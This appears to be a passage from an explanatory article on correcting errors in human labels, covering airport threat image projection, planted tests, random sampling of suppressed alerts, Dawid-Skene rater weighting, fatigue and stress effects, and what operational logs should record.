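Airports test security officers during ordinary work with software called threat image projection, which inserts an old X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the officer then sees a message saying whether the threat was planted. A message also appears if the officer misses a planted threat. After catching a planted threat, the officer checks the bag again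 without it.

Airports plant images in about 1 to 4% of bags. This also helps officers stay alert, because people are worse at finding things that almost never appear.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the officers. An officer whose detection rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, so planted images measure a skill that officers also use to find real items.

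Planted images also make the job look easier than it is. Officers found the item in 79% of covert tests, which was lower than their detection rate on planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted images look artificial. Detection of planted images also rose over the four years, perhaps because officers improved or because they remembered the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so up to 90% could have stayed the same from one year to the next.

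One shift contains too few planted images to measure one officer's performance. Buser and colleagues calculated that about 100 images per officer, and later nearly 200, were needed for 70% of the variation in officers' scores to reflect real differences rather than luck. An officer saw 345 on average in half a year, and may see only about three in a 20-minute session. But an airport can combine results from officers who work under the same conditions. If 100 officers each see three planted images at the end of a busy session and catch 80% of them overall, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

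### What planted threats show about workload

European rules limit officers to 20 minutes of continuous screening. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports on 22 airport officers who were allowed to screen bags for up to an hour. Their detection of planted threats declined over the session when the flow of bags was fast, but not when it was slow or average. Officers also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as the session went on. They could stop when they felt tired, so a compulsory hour might have worse effects.

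The paper cites a similar result from Meuter and Lacherez (2016). When officers had to check more than about five images a minute, they caught 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

The drop in both detections and searches suggests that officers became more reluctant to stop a bag, which would be a shift in criterion. Buser and colleagues could not confirm this because they didn't know the false-alarm rate. Their data didn't separate mistaken stops from stops for other items, such as water bottles.

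In Meuter and Lacherez's study, busy officers missed 6% of planted threats at first and 13% after half an hour. If a developer used officers' verdicts to train a screening model, a "clear" verdict given after half an hour would be about half as strong as evidence that the bag was safe, compared with one given at the start. The unknown false-alarm rate hardly affects this comparison, because officers clear most bags anyway.

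### Correcting labels from the same shift

A fuller correction needs planted harmless cases as well as planted threats. If people flag a share H of the planted threats and a share F of the planted harmless cases, then

share of real threats = (share of all cases flagged − F) / (H − F).

Suppose analysts on a late shift get 1,000 urgent security alerts and escalate 105. Planted alerts show that, at that hour, they escalate 60% of attacks and 5% of harmless alerts. Attacks then make up (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 10%, of the alerts.

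| | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Chance that the alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Closed | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

The developer still doesn't know which 40 of the closed alerts were attacks. But the model can train on the probabilities in the last column, so a closed alert from this shift counts as 4.5% likely to be an attack instead of certainly harmless.

The correction is accurate only if the planted attacks are as hard to catch as real ones. If they are easier and analysts catch 80% of them, the formula gives 7.3% instead of 10%. The formula is also unreliable when threats are very rare. If only one of 10,000 alerts is a real attack, an error of 0.1 percentage points in F amounts to ten alerts, ten times the number of attacks.

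Planting tests is safe only if the software can reveal the test before anybody acts on it. An airport officer loses a few seconds to a planted test, and the fake command in Anthropic's experiment never ran. A fake drug warning is riskier because a doctor might withhold a drug the patient needs.

### Showing some of the alerts a filter would hide

Planted cases test the operators but not the filter, which can be tested by showing a random share of the alerts it would have hidden. Sophos already does this, and a hospital could do the same with drug warnings.

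Suppose a filter would hide 10,000 drug warnings a month, and the hospital shows a random 2% of them anyway. Doctors see 200 and heed six. Each warning shown represents 50, so doctors would have heeded about 300 of the 10,000. With only six cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 110 to 640, but without the sample the hospital would have no estimate. When the developer retrains the filter, each label from the sample should count 50 times, because otherwise the hidden kinds of warning will seem 50 times rarer than they are.

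A small sample corrects mistakes slowly. In the earlier example of a filter that silences a useful warning by chance, doctors heeded that warning 10% of the time. If the hospital shows 2% of the silenced warnings, doctors will heed about one for every 500 that the filter handles. At 20 such warnings a month, a ward would get one sign that the warning is useful about every two years. The hospital could show a larger share of the warnings that would be most dangerous to miss.

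The sample also can't reveal warnings that doctors would wrongly dismiss. A pharmacist could look for these by reviewing the 200 cases later with the patients' charts, a job small enough to do every month.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It works only if several people judge the same cases.

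The method starts by treating the majority's answer to each case as right. It then calculates how often each person says yes when the supposed answer is yes (H) and when it is no (F). From these rates it works out a weight for each person's answers:

weight of a yes = ln(H / F)

weight of a no = ln((1 − F) / (1 − H)).

For each case, the method adds the weights of the yes answers, subtracts those of the no answers, and adjusts for how common yes cases are. The result is the log-odds that the right answer is yes. The method converts these log-odds to probabilities, uses them in place of the majority's answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

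If a person is equally accurate on both kinds of case, both weights equal ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the person's accuracy. A calm judgment that is 90% accurate has a weight of 2.20, and a hurried one that is 60% accurate has a weight of 0.41, so one calm judgment counts as much as about five independent hurried ones. Suppose a calm person calls a command dangerous and three hurried people call it safe. If dangerous and safe commands are equally common, the weighted total is 2.20 − 3 × 0.41, or about 0.98, which corresponds to a 73% probability that the command is dangerous. A majority vote would label it safe.

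Using two rates for each person also corrects for a tendency to favour one answer. The weights below come from the accuracy rates in the Melbourne packing experiment.

| Session and time used | Weight of a yes | Weight of a no |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, time to spare | 1.84 | 1.58 |
| Calm, all 40 seconds used | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Stressed, time to spare | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| Stressed, all 40 seconds used | 1.00 | 0.61 |

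People who were stressed and short of time said no too readily, so a no from them is weaker evidence than a yes, but a majority vote would count the two equally.

### Letting the error rates depend on conditions

Dawid and Skene's method gives each person fixed error rates. A developer could estimate separate rates for each person at each hour and workload, but most combinations would contain only a few labels. A more economical approach is to assume that a condition affects everyone by the same amount on the log-odds scale:

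log-odds of being right = the person's skill + the effect of the conditions.

If a person is 90% accurate when calm and 60% accurate when hurried, haste lowers their log-odds of being correct by 1.79, from 2.20 to 0.41. Applying the same drop to a colleague who is 95% accurate when calm takes their log-odds from 2.94 to 1.15, an accuracy of 76%. These log-odds are also the weights, so the developer can weight the colleague's hurried labels without having tested that colleague in a hurry.

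The assumption is convenient but doubtful, since people probably differ in how well they cope with haste. Conditions also aren't always the main source of error. In the hour-long screening sessions, differences between officers explained more than five times as much of the variation in detection as workload, time on task and the other measured conditions combined. Busy hours may also bring harder cases, which would make haste look more harmful than it is. Planting tests at random times avoids this problem.

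Weights can't repair every kind of label. Late takeovers stay late whatever weight they get, so developers have to move the corrections earlier instead.

### When the weights mislead

The method assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If five hurried people misread the same blurred image, their answers amount to one judgment with a weight of 0.41, not five with a total weight of 2.03. Shared working conditions can have the same effect on a larger scale, as with the 1,000 paid raters who count as 48.

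Shared errors can also lead the method to give less weight to the person who is right. Suppose three hurried people and one calm person review 200 commands, half of them dangerous. The calm person judges all 200 correctly. The hurried people judge the safe commands correctly, but the prompt cuts off the end of long commands, so all three approve the same 60 dangerous ones. The method scores each person against the majority's answers, which include those 60 mistakes, so the hurried people appear 100% accurate and the calm person only 70%. The next round gives the hurried people even more influence, which makes the mistakes permanent.

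Agreement alone can't show who is right, because the answers would look the same if the 60 commands were safe and the calm person were too nervous. More generally, the data would fit equally well if every supposedly correct answer were reversed and the people rated accurate were rated inaccurate, and vice versa. The method chooses between these two versions by assuming that the majority is right, which is a mistake whenever pressure makes most people wrong.

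Developers therefore need trusted answers, from delayed review or planted tests, to anchor the estimates, and a small number isn't enough. If hurried people get 60 of 100 test cases right, their true accuracy could be from about 50% to 70%, and the weight of their judgments from 0 to 0.85. With 1,000 test cases and the same proportion right, the range for the weight narrows to 0.28 to 0.53.

Many operational decisions, such as overrides and takeovers, also have only one judge, so there is no agreement to analyse until somebody judges the case again.

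### Giving work to people who are less tired

A manager who can predict errors might prevent some of them by giving each case to the person most likely to get it right at that moment. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, a 2025 master's thesis, tests this idea on simulated annotators. Its software predicts each annotator's accuracy from past accuracy, mood and recent workload, then gives the next item to whoever scores highest.

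This produced 37% more correct labels than choosing by past accuracy alone when each level of fatigue lowered an annotator's accuracy by two percentage points, and 42% more when the drop was four points. The accuracy of the models trained on the labels improved much less, by 2.5% and 3.7%. A model can often tolerate many random errors, which may explain the difference.

The gain in correct labels depends heavily on the assumptions. The thesis found no measurements of how much fatigue reduces accuracy in labelling, so the two and four points are guesses. The software that assigned the work used the same fatigue rule that generated the annotators' mistakes, whereas a real manager would have to discover the rule. Software that ignores fatigue can keep sending work to the same few people. In the simulation, someone who labelled all 408 items in two consecutive work periods would reach the 18th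 level of fatigue and lose 36 or 72 points of accuracy. Few managers would let that happen, so the comparison overstates how much the new method would help in a real office.

### Detecting stress from the body

Some researchers hope to measure an operator's state directly with wearable sensors. The best-known results come from laboratories. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues published WESAD, a dataset of sensor readings from 15 people who went through a mock interview like the one in Melbourne. Their software distinguished stress from other states with up to 93% accuracy.

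Even at that accuracy, the software would put many labels in the wrong group. Suppose operators are stressed during 10% of their judgments, and the software is right 93% of the time whether they are stressed or not. It would mark 15.6% of the judgments as stressed, and about 40% of those would have come from calm operators.

Sensors can also respond to the wrong kind of stress. In *Validating Stress Induction for Spaceflight Scenarios*, Nicole, Giguère and colleagues had 120 people do several simulated tasks at once under time pressure. Some faced only the time pressure, some also heard a disturbing noise, and others were also judged by observers. Breathing rate and participants' own ratings of stress rose in the stressful part. Heart rate differed clearly between the stressful and easy parts only for the people judged by observers. A detector based on heart rate could therefore miss stress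 from a deadline, and the combination of stress and a deadline did the most damage in Melbourne.

Weighting labels by heart rate and breathing also raises a privacy objection. These are health data, and an employer who collects them for this purpose could also use them to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Workers who fear this may refuse to wear the sensors. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from such data, except for medical or safety reasons, and improving a training set may not qualify for either exception.

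Recording working conditions is less intrusive than collecting data about operators' bodies. Workplace software often already records the length of the queue, the deadline and the time since the last break. This information can still be used to monitor staff, so a company should restrict who sees it.

### What the log has to record

A log that contains only the case and the operator's answer supports none of these remedies. The table lists what else they need.

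| Information to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A code for the person, without a name | Estimating each person's error rates |
| When the case appeared, when the answer came and any deadline | Separating hurried judgments from calm ones |
| Queue length, hours worked and time since the last break | Estimating the effect of workload and fatigue |
| What the screen showed, including any machine recommendation and the software version | Letting a reviewer judge the same case, and finding errors that several people share |
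| Whether the person answered, ignored the case or had it answered by an automatic rule | Keeping silence and automation out of the human labels |
| Whether the case was a planted test or part of a random sample, and the chance of its selection | Measuring errors and weighting the sample correctly |
| Every later verdict, beside the original one, with what the reviewer knew | Checking for hindsight bias and measuring how often verdicts change |

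The operator's reason is useful too, when there is time to give one. Staff at Vanderbilt typed 85,886 comments on alerts in one year (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024, *Why do users override alerts?*). Comments on a reminder about flu vaccination included "patient declined" and "defer to primary team". Both look like rejections in a log of clicks, but neither means the reminder was wrong.

Records of preference ratings for language models rarely contain this much detail. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that the datasets available to researchers often include timestamps and sometimes a code for the rater, but usually not workload, breaks, time on task or what the rater had read before. Nobody can reliably reconstruct those details after the shift.
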